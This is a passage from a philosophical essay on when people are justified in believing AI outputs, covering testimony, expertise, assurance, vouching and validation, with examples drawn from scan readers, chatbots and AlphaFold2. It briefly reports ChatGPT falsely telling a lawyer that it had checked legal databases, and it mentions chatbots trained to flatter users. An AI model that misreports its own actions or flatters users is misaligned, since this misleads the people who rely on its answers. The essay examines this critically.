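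It is harder to say how specific this evidence has to be. The record of AI in general is nearly useless, for much the same reason Fricker gave about testimony in general. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, adds that nobody can count all the failed attempts to train a neural network, and that these failures should not count against a network that works. Even the record of one chatbot may be too general. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, points out that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and wording of the question, and that its developers may have altered it since the last conversation. If they have fixed a notorious wrong answer, they may have improved the chatbot or patched only that answer. The relevant evidence is therefore about the chatbot's current version and the kind of question being asked.

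*Caveat usor: Trust and Epistemic Vigilance towards AI* (2023) argues that even with good evidence, people should never trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is, because any judgement that something is trustworthy can be wrong. Some non-reductionists similarly require hearers to watch for defeaters, or reasons to doubt what they are told. This is reasonable advice for a radiologist, who can look at the scan again, but a patient who sees only a one-word result can't tell from it whether it is right.

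### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Suppose the program returns "malignant" but a radiologist thinks the nodule is harmless. A right to believe sources by default doesn't help the patient, who can't believe both. Goldman examined this kind of problem, in which a novice has to choose between two people who claim to be experts but can't rely on her own opinions about the subject. Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman thought it could be better than that, and listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

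An argument can help a novice directly if she is justified in accepting its premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Experts' arguments rarely work this way because they depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which outsiders cannot check. The novice may still learn indirectly from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman also considers the speed and smoothness of their replies, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can fake these.

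The scan reader offers no arguments. A chatbot offers plenty, and a reader who can check each step gets the same direct help as from a human's argument. The indirect evidence is much weaker. A person who replies instantly and in the right vocabulary has usually spent years with the subject, whereas a chatbot writes fluently about nearly everything, including things it gets wrong. It can also produce a rebuttal to almost any point, so having the last word means little. (How people in fact respond to machine explanations is a separate matter, which researchers have tested.)

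Appraisals include credentials, such as degrees and licences. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept. AI systems can pass professional examinations too, but a pass may be weaker evidence of their reliability. An examination for doctors tests a few abilities and leaves out many others, such as noticing that a scan is upside down, because nearly every human candidate who can answer the questions has those abilities too. A program might answer the questions without having the untested abilities. Appraisals by people who have tested the program on the relevant task are much better evidence. They may be the best evidence available to the patient, provided that the testers do not depend on the company that sells the program.

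As for interests and bias, Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts it as an advantage of some AI systems that they don't get tired and work without social or economic pressure. But as with the scan reader, a novice can still suspect the company's motives. A company that earns more when users come back has a reason to train a chatbot to flatter them, and this can skew the chatbot's answers even if the chatbot itself wants nothing. A novice therefore also has to check the answers for systematic errors.

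A source's track record is the evidence of reliability least affected when the source cannot show its reasons. Novices can often judge a track record because claims that only experts can assess at first can sometimes be checked by anyone later. Most people can't check an astronomer's calculations when she predicts an eclipse, but they can look up on the day. Similarly, a biopsy can show whether a scan was correctly labelled "malignant". Programs can also build up records faster than people, since a hospital can run one on ten thousand old scans in an afternoon. Separate evidence bears on how far such test results support the program's next answer.

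Users who know a subject can also test a system themselves. Philip Kitcher, whom Goldman discusses, uses the term "direct calibration" for cases where a scientist judges a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with her own. A historian can do this with a chatbot's answers about history. It would be risky for her to conclude that the chatbot is equally good at chemistry, where she can't compare its answers with her own knowledge.

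### What agreement is worth

The patient might also ask a second program. Goldman was wary of relying on the number of sources that agree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no support to the guru's word, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector, someone who would agree with the guru equally readily whether the guru was right or wrong.

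Suppose the patient starts at even odds that the nodule is malignant, and a program is right 80% of the time for both malignant and benign nodules. If it returns "malignant", the odds become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. If a second program is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first program's, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%. If the second program merely copies the first, it would have agreed whether or not the first was right, so the probability stays at 80%.

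AI models usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Two language models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web pages, and a popular mistake on those pages can end up in both. Suppose that on half of all questions every model gives the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that on the other half the models answer independently, each again with 80% accuracy. Nobody can tell which questions are which. If the truth is "malignant", the chance that two models both return it is:

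½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8² = 0.72

If the nodule is harmless, the chance that both wrongly return "malignant" is:

½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.12

The odds are therefore 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. The second model has added something, but less than half of what an independent one would have added.

Asking more models soon stops helping. With three the probability is still about 86%, and with ten it drops to about 82%. If the ten models were independent, their agreement would make the odds more than a million to one. But ten independent models with 80% accuracy would all be right only about one time in nine. When all ten agree, it is probably because this is one of the questions on which they share an answer, and in that case their agreement is little better evidence than one model's answer.

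The numbers are invented, and real models do not divide questions so neatly. But the example shows why it helps to check how often the models make the *same* mistake on questions with known answers, and not just count how many agree. A source that works differently can provide more evidence than another model of the same kind, even if it is somewhat less accurate. For the patient, this source could be a radiologist, but a radiologist's opinion would add less if the programs learned from scans that radiologists had labelled, since the programs may have picked up the radiologists' mistakes.

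### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

A hearer who has good evidence that a source is more reliable than she is must still decide what to do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons, not be added to them. According to *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), she was inspired by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose model was an arbitrator. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator are supposed to act on the decision, not weigh it alongside the considerations they were already arguing about.

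The main argument for replacement is accuracy. Suppose a program judges 90 of every 100 nodules correctly, a doctor judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 of the 100, and the program will be right on 18 of those. If the doctor always follows the program, she gets 90 right. If she follows her own judgement whenever they disagree, she gets 80 right. A compromise, such as tossing a coin over each disagreement, gets her 85 on average.

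Lange argues that a user should treat an AI's output as a "contributory reason", which she combines with her own reasons instead of replacing them. He thinks the standard objections to replacement are stronger when the authority is a machine. An authority can overlook something the layperson knows, and users may wrongly assume that an impressive program has already taken everything into account. People can become trapped in a community with bad authorities, and an AI system shows little of the hesitation or visible bad reasoning that might alert them. Someone who gives up her own reasons usually gets the authority's reasons in exchange, but a program that returns one word leaves her with none.

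The doctor's figures support Lange more than they first seem to. When she and the program agree, they are right about 72 nodules out of 74, or 97%. When they disagree, the program is right about 18 out of 26, or 69%. If she discarded her own opinion, she would be 90% confident every time and would never know which patients most needed a biopsy. If she weighed it properly, she would still follow the program in every case, so she would lose no accuracy, but she would have a much better idea of when the program might be wrong. The argument for replacement therefore applies only to people who weigh their own opinions badly, though many people may do so.

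If the patient's own guess about the nodule is no better than chance, however, she has nothing of her own to weigh, and she should do the same thing on either view.

Lange's own rule is also closer to replacement than its name suggests. The user defers to the system by default, and withholds or reconsiders only if:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
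- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees; or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Defenders of replacement can accept most of this list, because they also allow that evidence against an authority can cancel its authority. The disagreement is over the last condition, which is easy to apply to the scan reader because it receives only an image. If the doctor knows that the patient once had tuberculosis, which can leave scars in the lung, she has a reason that the program lacked. But if she worries about the nodule's ragged edge, the program may already have used it, and she would be counting the same evidence twice. With a chatbot that has read the patient's whole file, she may be unable to tell which of her reasons are new to it.

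### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Lange assumes that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than the user to supply what she wants to know. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny this, arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They also reject the idea that people have a duty to rely on a system just because it is highly accurate. On their view, a person who has properly made an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. The University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine adds, in its announcement of the paper, that AI can hold only a weak kind of authority, in certain contexts.

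In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) rejects the argument that, because laypeople can't follow the reasoning of either an expert or a neural network, both are black boxes and deserve the same blind trust. Boisseau denies that sharing some degree of opacity makes them alike in this way. They certainly differ in that other radiologists can follow a radiologist's reasoning and correct it on the patient's behalf.

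Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the analogy. They say its defenders need to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that AI may be a new case of this.

This dispute is partly about how to define "expert". Goldman defined an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A program without beliefs fails this test however accurate it is. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, discusses recent definitions that mention only an expert's social function. If that function is to help laypeople get true answers, a good program might qualify. The patient does not have to choose between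 these definitions. If Ferrario and colleagues are right about understanding, that matters to her mainly where the program's lack of understanding would cause it to make mistakes.

Magnus thinks that chatbots, at least, do have such a defect. He argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has only a model of what people write, with no independent connection to the world. In 2023, two lawyers were fined after citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing. Chatbots can now search such databases, so this example is out of date. Magnus's general argument is also weaker than it looks. He accepts that a language model trained on games of Othello formed an internal representation of the board, but says that in a chatbot any such representation would be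 part of a model of discourse, where other text could interfere with it. That would explain occasional errors, but their frequency has to be measured, and they may be rare enough for people to rely on the answers.

Duede argues that neither instruments nor experts are the right model for neural networks. Some instruments, such as Geiger counters, work because a physical process connects them to what they measure, whether or not anyone understands that process. Galileo's contemporaries did not know why lenses magnify, but once they had learned when a telescope worked well, they could rely on the physical process. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure, and scientists trust them because they know which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. A neural network also carries out a procedure, but it learned the procedure from data, and nobody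 can yet state its principles. To reject the comparison with experts, Duede relies on Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. Duede argues that nobody can assess a network's reasons, even if it has them.

Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but in some new way that philosophers have yet to work out, perhaps with the help of experiments on the networks themselves.

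The contrast with physical instruments seems too sharp. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it works. Aspirin acts by a physical process, but it can cause bleeding in some patients, so doctors had to learn from experience whom it helped and whom it harmed. Mercury is easier to trust because it expands smoothly, so someone who has checked a thermometer at 10 and 30 degrees can be fairly confident about 20. A neural network that has read two scans correctly may still misread a third that resembles them. That is a good reason to test a network more than a thermometer, but people already know how to justify relying on something that behaves unevenly.

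## The view that someone must answer for what is said

According to the assurance view of testimony, a person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives you a reason to believe it that a mere sign cannot give. On this view, trusting a speaker differs importantly from relying on aspirin, because doctors learned from experience when to rely on aspirin, which asserts nothing.

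Suppose the patient sees a radiologist frown at her scan. She may take the frown as a sign of bad news, but if the radiologist was frowning because of a toothache, the mistake is the patient's own. If the radiologist instead tells her that the nodule is malignant, the radiologist has given her word, and the patient can blame her if she spoke carelessly. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman developed this idea into a theory of testimony. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, reduces the view to two claims: that giving assurances is an important part of how people communicate, and that an assurance can provide a distinctive kind of justification, which is sometimes enough for knowledge.

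The main argument for the view is that hearers can refer challenges back to the speaker. In Nickel's example, Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If Macy then challenges the friend to prove it, the friend can answer that Frost told him so rather than search the shelves, and it is then up to Frost to defend the claim. Benjamin McMyler argues that referring the challenge to Frost would make no sense if Frost's statement were only evidence, because people must themselves defend the conclusions they draw from evidence.

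The patient can also refer challenges to someone else. If her sister doubts a radiologist's diagnosis, the patient can send her to the radiologist, who can point to the nodule's ragged edge. If the diagnosis came from the program, the patient can send her to the hospital, whose staff can defend their decision to use the program but can't say why it labelled this nodule malignant.

Not every statement is an assurance. A student who answers an exam question asserts her answer, but she isn't inviting the examiner to rely on it. Krista Lawlor suggests that someone who gives an assurance guarantees that she can rule out the reasonable alternatives, so the hearer can stop inquiring, at least for now. A company that tells users to check its chatbot's answers seems to be refusing to give this guarantee.

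### Responsibility and truth

The obvious objection is that taking responsibility for a statement doesn't make it more likely to be true. Liars give assurances, and so do people who are sincerely mistaken. Nickel's example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean. In 2011 it emerged that he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students had believed him because he was experienced, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to lose. They could blame him afterwards, but that didn't make the beliefs they had already formed any more likely to be true.

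One reply is that people speak more carefully when others can hold them to account. Suppose a radiologist examines 100 nodules. She is sure about 60 and right about 57 of those. She has doubts about the other 40 and is right about only 24. If nobody could hold her to account, she might give a verdict on all 100 and be right 81% of the time. If she knows she will have to defend what she says, she may give a verdict only when she is sure, and then she will be right 95% of the time. A patient who understands this has a better reason to believe her.

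This is a good reply, but it depends on reliability. The patient has a better reason to trust the radiologist because a smaller share of the radiologist's verdicts are false, and a program could have an equally low share without being responsible to anyone. Its engineers could set it to return "uncertain" for the harder nodules. Developers also correct a system during training when its answers are wrong, and this changes its later answers, much as blame can change how a person speaks. The system may not mind the correction, but that doesn't matter to a patient who wants to know whether she has cancer.

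Another answer, from Hinchman, is that a good speaker adapts her assurance to what the hearer needs. Nickel illustrates this with an example. Henrik wants to know whether the food in the fridge is still edible, and he has a device that reads Serena's mind. The device correctly shows that she believes it is. But Henrik may have had food poisoning recently, and the device doesn't show whether the food would meet his standards. If Serena knows about his illness and tells him the food is fine, she takes responsibility for its being fine by his standards.

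This is an advantage of asking a person. The scan reader applies the same cut-off to everybody, even though a frail patient, for whom a biopsy is dangerous, may need more certainty than a healthy one. But a program that took the patient's circumstances into account could have this advantage too.

Jennifer Lackey and other critics press the objection with the example of an eavesdropper. Suppose the patient's husband is listening behind a curtain when the radiologist gives her the result. The radiologist doesn't know he is there, so has assured him of nothing. Yet the husband has heard the same words from the same competent person, and it would be odd if his wife had a good reason to believe the diagnosis and he didn't.

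McMyler thinks their reasons do differ. On his account, the radiologist gave her word to the patient, as she might make a promise, and someone who overhears a promise can't demand that the speaker keep it. The husband can treat what he heard as evidence, but he can't refer challenges to his belief back to her. Lawlor disagrees, and thinks eavesdroppers have the same right to challenge a speaker as the person addressed. John Turri found some evidence that people ordinarily deny eavesdroppers this right, but Nickel suggests privacy may explain this, since it is intrusive to demand reasons from someone who wasn't talking to you.

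Whoever is right about this, the husband is as likely as his wife to end up with a true belief. He would be worse off only if the radiologist had adapted her words to his wife, as Serena did for Henrik. Someone with a weaker stomach than Henrik's who overheard Serena say the food was fine would have reason to hesitate. A reliabilist can explain this, because her statement is a less reliable guide to what that person can eat. The assurance view therefore explains what hearers may demand from speakers better than it explains why hearers should believe them.

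### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady start from Brandom's philosophy of language and reach a stricter conclusion about machines. Their argument has six steps:

1. To assert something is to commit oneself to defending it.
2. Only something that people can hold responsible can make such a commitment.
3. People cannot hold machines responsible for what they do.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and therefore cannot testify.
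5. An output that nobody has asserted gives no reason for belief.
6. So a machine's output gives no reason for belief until a person vouches for it.

Step 1 comes from Brandom, who thinks that understanding a claim means grasping what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that a wire is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and act accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and says that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the right words without grasping what they commit a speaker to.

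Sparrow and Flenady support step 3 with an argument about bodies. They think we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine it feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces and voices. We couldn't do this with something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit that this argument is controversial. People also often hold companies responsible, even though companies don't have faces. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this claim about bodies, because most philosophers who have considered the matter accept step 3, often for other reasons.

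The first four steps could all be true without causing the patient any trouble. A rash is a reason to think that a child has measles, even though it doesn't assert that she does. The argument therefore depends on step 5, which Sparrow and Flenady support with Brandom's parrot. When a person says that something is red, hearers can use what she said as a premise in their own reasoning. When the parrot squawks "That is red!", Brandom thinks they can use only the fact that such squawks and red things reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs, like the squawks, have no conceptual content.

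But someone who knows that the parrot is reliable can infer from its squawk that there is something red in front of it. She can then use this as a premise to conclude, for example, that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green. She reaches the same conclusions as someone who heard it from a friend, but she has to make the inference from the parrot's reliability first. The parrot can't defend its squawk, and she can't blame it if she turns out to be wrong.

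Language models don't fit the comparison very well. People can check the parrot's one squawk against red things hundreds of times, but a language model often produces a sentence that nobody has written before, so that sentence has no track record. To measure the model's reliability, testers have to read its sentences, sort them by subject and check whether they are true, which they couldn't do with meaningless noises. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that readers supply the meaning, as they would if the wind blew sand into the shape of a word. Even so, if the sentences keep turning out to be true as readers interpret them, readers have a reason to believe the next one.

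Sparrow and Flenady also point out that ChatGPT can produce the sentence "if something is red then it is coloured" but can't stop at a red light or take the blame for failing to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so only the point about blame applies to machines in general.

### What entitles someone to vouch

According to Sparrow and Flenady, people rarely notice the testimony gap because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before they use it. The patient may think she is relying on the program when she is really relying on a designer, manufacturer or regulator who has taken responsibility for its outputs. This responsibility is hard to fulfil. If someone disputes the diagnosis and the person who vouched for the program can reply only that the machine said so, that reply is an excuse and not a justification. It may also be unjust to hold people responsible for a machine's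 claims if they never agreed to vouch for it or couldn't know how it reached them.

Sparrow and Flenady think the community decides who may vouch for a machine, and that it can change its mind later, as judges do when they revise the common law. Someone who vouches for a machine usually needs some way of telling whether it is working properly, and some standing among her peers, such as membership of a professional association or a history of sound judgement. But she doesn't always need a complete explanation of how the machine works. They concede that it may be enough for a person with this kind of standing to have observed over time that the machine is reliable.

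This concession undermines step 5. Suppose a radiologist compares the program's results with 500 biopsies, finds that they nearly always agree, and decides to vouch for the program. If its outputs are worthless as evidence until someone vouches for them, she is no more entitled to vouch for the program than for a coin toss. If the record entitles her to vouch, then it gave her a reason to believe the program's next result before she vouched.

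Sparrow and Flenady can answer, as they do about the parrot, that the radiologist drew the inference and is responsible for it. That is true, but a sailor who infers from dark clouds that a storm is coming is also responsible for that inference, and nobody thinks someone must vouch for the clouds. If vouching means only answering for one's own conclusions, everyone who draws a conclusion does it, and the requirement rules nothing out.

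The concession helps reductionists more than process reliabilists. The radiologist is entitled to vouch for the program because she has *observed* that it is reliable. If it were equally reliable but untested, she wouldn't be entitled to vouch for it, but a process reliabilist could still say that a patient was justified in believing it.

Some questions about responsibility remain even when a machine's record is excellent. Sparrow and Flenady discuss predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime. If a police force used the forecasts to justify arrests in a minority community it had long over-policed, engineers could not defend this use just by showing that the software was reliable. The force would also have to justify how it used the forecasts.

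The patient has a more ordinary reason to want someone to vouch for what she is told. She can't compare 500 results with biopsies herself, so she needs someone who has done it carefully, and she has more reason to believe that person if they would suffer for lying about it. Courts, regulators and outside evaluators may help if they can hold that person to account.

### Commitments that nobody holds

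Chatbots raise a problem that the scan reader doesn't, because they produce apologies and promises as well as statements. Some philosophers, including Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, treat a chatbot as a proxy. On this account, the people or companies behind it speak through it and are responsible for what it tells users. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr accepts this for purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he denies that the account works for conversation with more sophisticated chatbots.

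Löhr imagines a future Alexa that takes about a year to adapt to its owner and is sold with a warning that it will make mistakes while it learns. It tells its owner that the sun is shining when it isn't. It also fails to turn on the oven at six, so the owner comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with it. Löhr argues that Amazon is not responsible for these failures, because it couldn't predict or control them and the product works as advertised. Alexa doesn't seem able to take responsibility either. Yet asserting or promising something normally commits the speaker to a particular hearer, so there seem to be commitments here that nobody holds. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

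This argument confuses being committed to a statement with being at fault for it. Suppose a neighbour reads on a bank's website that it is open on Sunday and tells you so, but you find it closed. She did nothing wrong, but she still has to take back what she said. Amazon could likewise be committed to correcting a false statement from Alexa even if it couldn't have prevented the error. Whether Amazon has made this commitment depends on what it told its customers and what the law requires, so its lack of control over each sentence doesn't settle the matter.

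Löhr's other option is also less alarming than he suggests. People talk of a clock "saying" three or a satnav "telling" them to turn left without supposing that either has given its word. Conversation with a chatbot could also be a form of make-believe, as Fintan Mallory has proposed.

But Löhr is right that people can easily be misled here. When a chatbot produces "I promise to be more careful", a user may count on an improvement that nobody has committed to making. She should treat the sentence like any other output and believe it only if she has evidence that the chatbot does better after such promises.

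### Whether AI output is testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three grounds on which philosophers deny that AI systems can testify.

The first is that they have no intentions. Freiman notes that Coady and Lackey both count some private diaries as testimony, including Sylvia Plath's, which were published after her death. This shows that a person can testify without intending to inform anyone, but Plath did intend to write what she wrote. Lackey restricts testimony to persons, who have desires, goals and motives.

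Another reason is that nobody can assess a machine as a rational and responsible believer. Sanford Goldberg observes that if a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used it, but not the computer.

Finally, many philosophers think that testimony requires trust and that machines are not proper objects of trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that this second claim holds in medicine because an AI system, unlike a human clinician, has no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests.

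Freiman agrees that machines lack these human characteristics, but he thinks philosophers still need a way to describe what people learn from conversation with AI. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge of a proposition in this way if:

- an AI system produces an output that states the proposition or allows the person to infer it;
- an AI system generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it without any other person being directly involved;
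- the person experiences the output much as she would experience testimony from a human; and
- the proposition is true.

For Freiman, a virtual assistant qualifies when it reports the latest number of Covid-19 vaccinations from an official database, because no person thought of that sentence or decided to send it. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction doesn't qualify, because a person composed the instruction in advance. A phone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother doesn't qualify either, because the brother is the one testifying.

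Freiman's definition, as worded, is too broad. Suppose a chatbot with a pleasant human voice correctly guesses that a coin has landed heads. A listener who believed it would meet all four conditions without knowing how the coin had landed. Freiman presumably means to describe how people get knowledge from AI, not when they have it, and the definition would then need some condition about reliability or evidence. Requiring the source to resemble a human doesn't help, because a human voice makes an answer no more accurate and may lead people to trust it more than they should.

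Elizabeth Fricker reached a similar position without a new category. She called automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but allowed that someone who learned the voice was automated could keep the same basis for believing it. This seems right, because a passenger's main reason for believing the announcement is that trains usually leave at the announced times.

### Trust between scientists

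Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists, like patients, can't do without trust, even though they can test what others tell them. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which goes back to Hardwig. Scientists can't double-check everything their colleagues do, and often lack the expertise to try, so they have to trust them not to invent data, work carelessly or steal ideas. They also have to trust each other's value judgements, such as how much risk of a false result to accept. Scientists limit these risks through training, documentation and peer review, but they then have to trust the reviewers to be honest and thorough.

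Instruments fit this view as long as someone understands them. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it, who can answer for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can do this for many AI systems, because these systems are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Their designers don't know everything relevant to how the systems reach their results, so they can't take informed responsibility for them. Scientists who use these systems still depend on them, but have no suitable person to trust.

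Researchers designed a small, round, psychedelic-looking patch that anyone could print and put in a scene to make image classifiers label it a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked. A scientist would probably notice if a program labelled a seagull a toaster, but she might miss a less obvious mistake.

Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that their account doesn't distinguish trust from reliance and omits responsibility. She also considers treating a scientist and her program as a single extended agent. The philosopher Andy Clark defends a version of this idea and points out that people use their own memories without monitoring how they work. Koskinen replies that scientists justify claims by giving public reasons that others can check, not by appealing to whatever went on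 in their heads. When a neural network has sorted a huge collection of images, perhaps nobody can give such reasons for how it sorted them.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen demands too much of a responsible person. She assumes that to take full responsibility for a system, someone has to understand everything that matters to how it works. Peters thinks it is enough if the person can design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He gives the example of a father who is liable for damage his three-year-old son causes, even if he has no idea why the boy did it. He also argues that scientists don't fully understand their own thinking, so Koskinen's standard would prevent them from taking responsibility even for their own conclusions.

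The example of the child is weaker than it looks, because a father who pays for a window his son broke hasn't vouched for what his son says. If the son reports a wolf in the garden, the father's liability gives the neighbours no reason to believe the boy. Koskinen makes a similar distinction in a later response, which Peters quotes. She agrees that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for opaque systems, but denies that they can take the informed responsibility that scientists need from each other.

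The comparison with scientists is more convincing. Hospitals rely on experienced pathologists who couldn't list everything that influenced how they classified a tissue sample. Koskinen can say that a pathologist can give reasons others can check, but those reasons may not include everything that affected her judgement. Peters infers that trust and responsibility come in degrees, depending on how much uncertainty remains. He doesn't think accuracy is enough, and also wants experts to validate the system, scientists to help design it, and developers to monitor it and provide reasonably faithful explanations.

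### AlphaFold2 and the people who test

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, answers Koskinen with the example of AlphaFold2. Nobody understands everything the network learned in training. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system even if there is nobody with that understanding to trust, as long as trustworthy researchers have convincingly shown, through adequate empirical tests, that it is reliable in the relevant context.

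AlphaFold2 went through an unusually good test, a competition called CASP that scientists have run every two years since 1994. Teams predict the shapes of proteins before the measured shapes become public, and the assessors don't know which team made which prediction. In 2020, AlphaFold2's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements for at least two-thirds of the proteins.

A biologist who relies on this result has to trust that the laboratories measured the proteins correctly, the organisers kept the answers secret, and the assessors scored the predictions fairly. None of these people needs to know how the network works, but they can take informed responsibility for the test because they know how they carried it out. The radiologist answered for her comparison of the program with 500 biopsies in the same way. Ortmann's reply therefore keeps much of what Koskinen wanted,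 because responsible people still vouch for the result.

Value judgements are harder to handle this way. Suppose the scan reader examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. With one cut-off, it misses 5 cancers and 90 healthy people have unnecessary biopsies. With another, it misses 20 cancers but only 20 healthy people have biopsies. Testers can report these numbers without looking inside the scan reader, and doctors and patients can then argue about which cut-off is better. But if it missed far more cancers in people with scarred lungs and testers had not counted those patients separately, nobody could take informed responsibility for that choice.

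Scientists also rely on many predictions that nobody has tested individually. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (Zakharova 2024) points out that researchers take most of AlphaFold's predictions at face value when they build further models, for example in drug discovery, and do experiments only much later. Zakharova argues that one of three claims must be false: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions alone are scientific knowledge only if someone could derive them from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. Zakharova rejects the third. On this account, science as a whole can have knowledge that no individual scientist has, provided that the predictions are trustworthy and play the right role in scientific work.

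The condition that the predictions are trustworthy is essential, since scientists may adopt a system simply because it is useful. According to *Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI in genomics, AlphaFold had become ordinary infrastructure in biology by 2025, and its adoption showed that scientists valued the result rather than the process. But adoption does not show that results are trustworthy, since Stapel's colleagues also built on his fraudulent work. The better reason to rely on AlphaFold2 is that people outside the company compared its predictions with measurements its makers had not seen.

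## The view that the reasons must be handed over

A good test can show that the scan reader is usually right without showing why it labelled this patient's nodule malignant. Some philosophers think doctors need to know why before they act on the label.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two views. According to the Explanation View, a doctor is justified in using an opaque program's output only if she gets an explanation that lets her understand why the program produced it. According to the Validation View, she is justified if the program has passed safety and reliability tests like those required for drugs and medical devices. The views conflict only over programs that have passed their tests but that nobody can explain. Neither implies that an explanation would be enough without tests.

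Both views are about using an output to make a decision, which is different from believing it. Holm defends the Explanation View for many decisions, but accepts that thorough tests may give a doctor good reason to think a program is right. A reliabilist about belief could therefore agree with Holm about decisions.

### Mary's decision

Holm argues that good medicine combines research evidence with the doctor's expertise and the patient's values, and that doctor and patient should often decide together. His main example comes from Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. Mary has a type of breast cancer that doctors don't understand well. A network trained on data from millions of patients predicts that removing both her breasts is likely to succeed, and that chemotherapy and a hormonal treatment are unlikely to. Her doctor can describe the side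 effects of each treatment, but he can't explain why surgery ranks so far above the hormonal treatment, which she would strongly prefer. Bjerring and Busch think she therefore can't make an informed decision. Holm concludes that accuracy isn't enough when doctors and patients should decide together, though it may be enough for other decisions.

It isn't obvious what an explanation would add. Suppose the network gives surgery a 90% chance of success and the hormonal treatment 40%. If Mary knows these figures and what each treatment would do to her life, she can decide whether the extra 50 percentage points are worth the operation. An explanation of the cancer biology that left both figures unchanged might comfort her, but she would still face the same choice.

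But some explanations could reasonably change her mind. Perhaps the hormonal treatment scored low because many earlier patients stopped taking it when the side effects got bad. If Mary is sure she would keep taking it, 40% is too low for her. Or perhaps the developers counted only survival after ten years as success, and she cares more about how she will live until then. The developers can tell her how they defined success without understanding what the network learned, but someone has to work out what drove the prediction to find out whether patients stopping treatment lowered the score.

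Like Durán and Jongsma, Holm points out that even an accurate output doesn't settle what to do. A patient might refuse the treatment most likely to work because it would end an activity she loves. But the same would be true if doctors understood the program perfectly, so this doesn't show that programs need to be explainable.

### Treatments nobody can explain

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended something close to the Validation View by pointing out that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise people's moods for more than half a century, but they still aren't certain why it works. They are justified in prescribing it because clinical trials have shown that it helps. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) applies London's argument to language models that write out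 their reasoning. It argues that doctors should look for well-designed studies showing that patients do better when doctors use the system.

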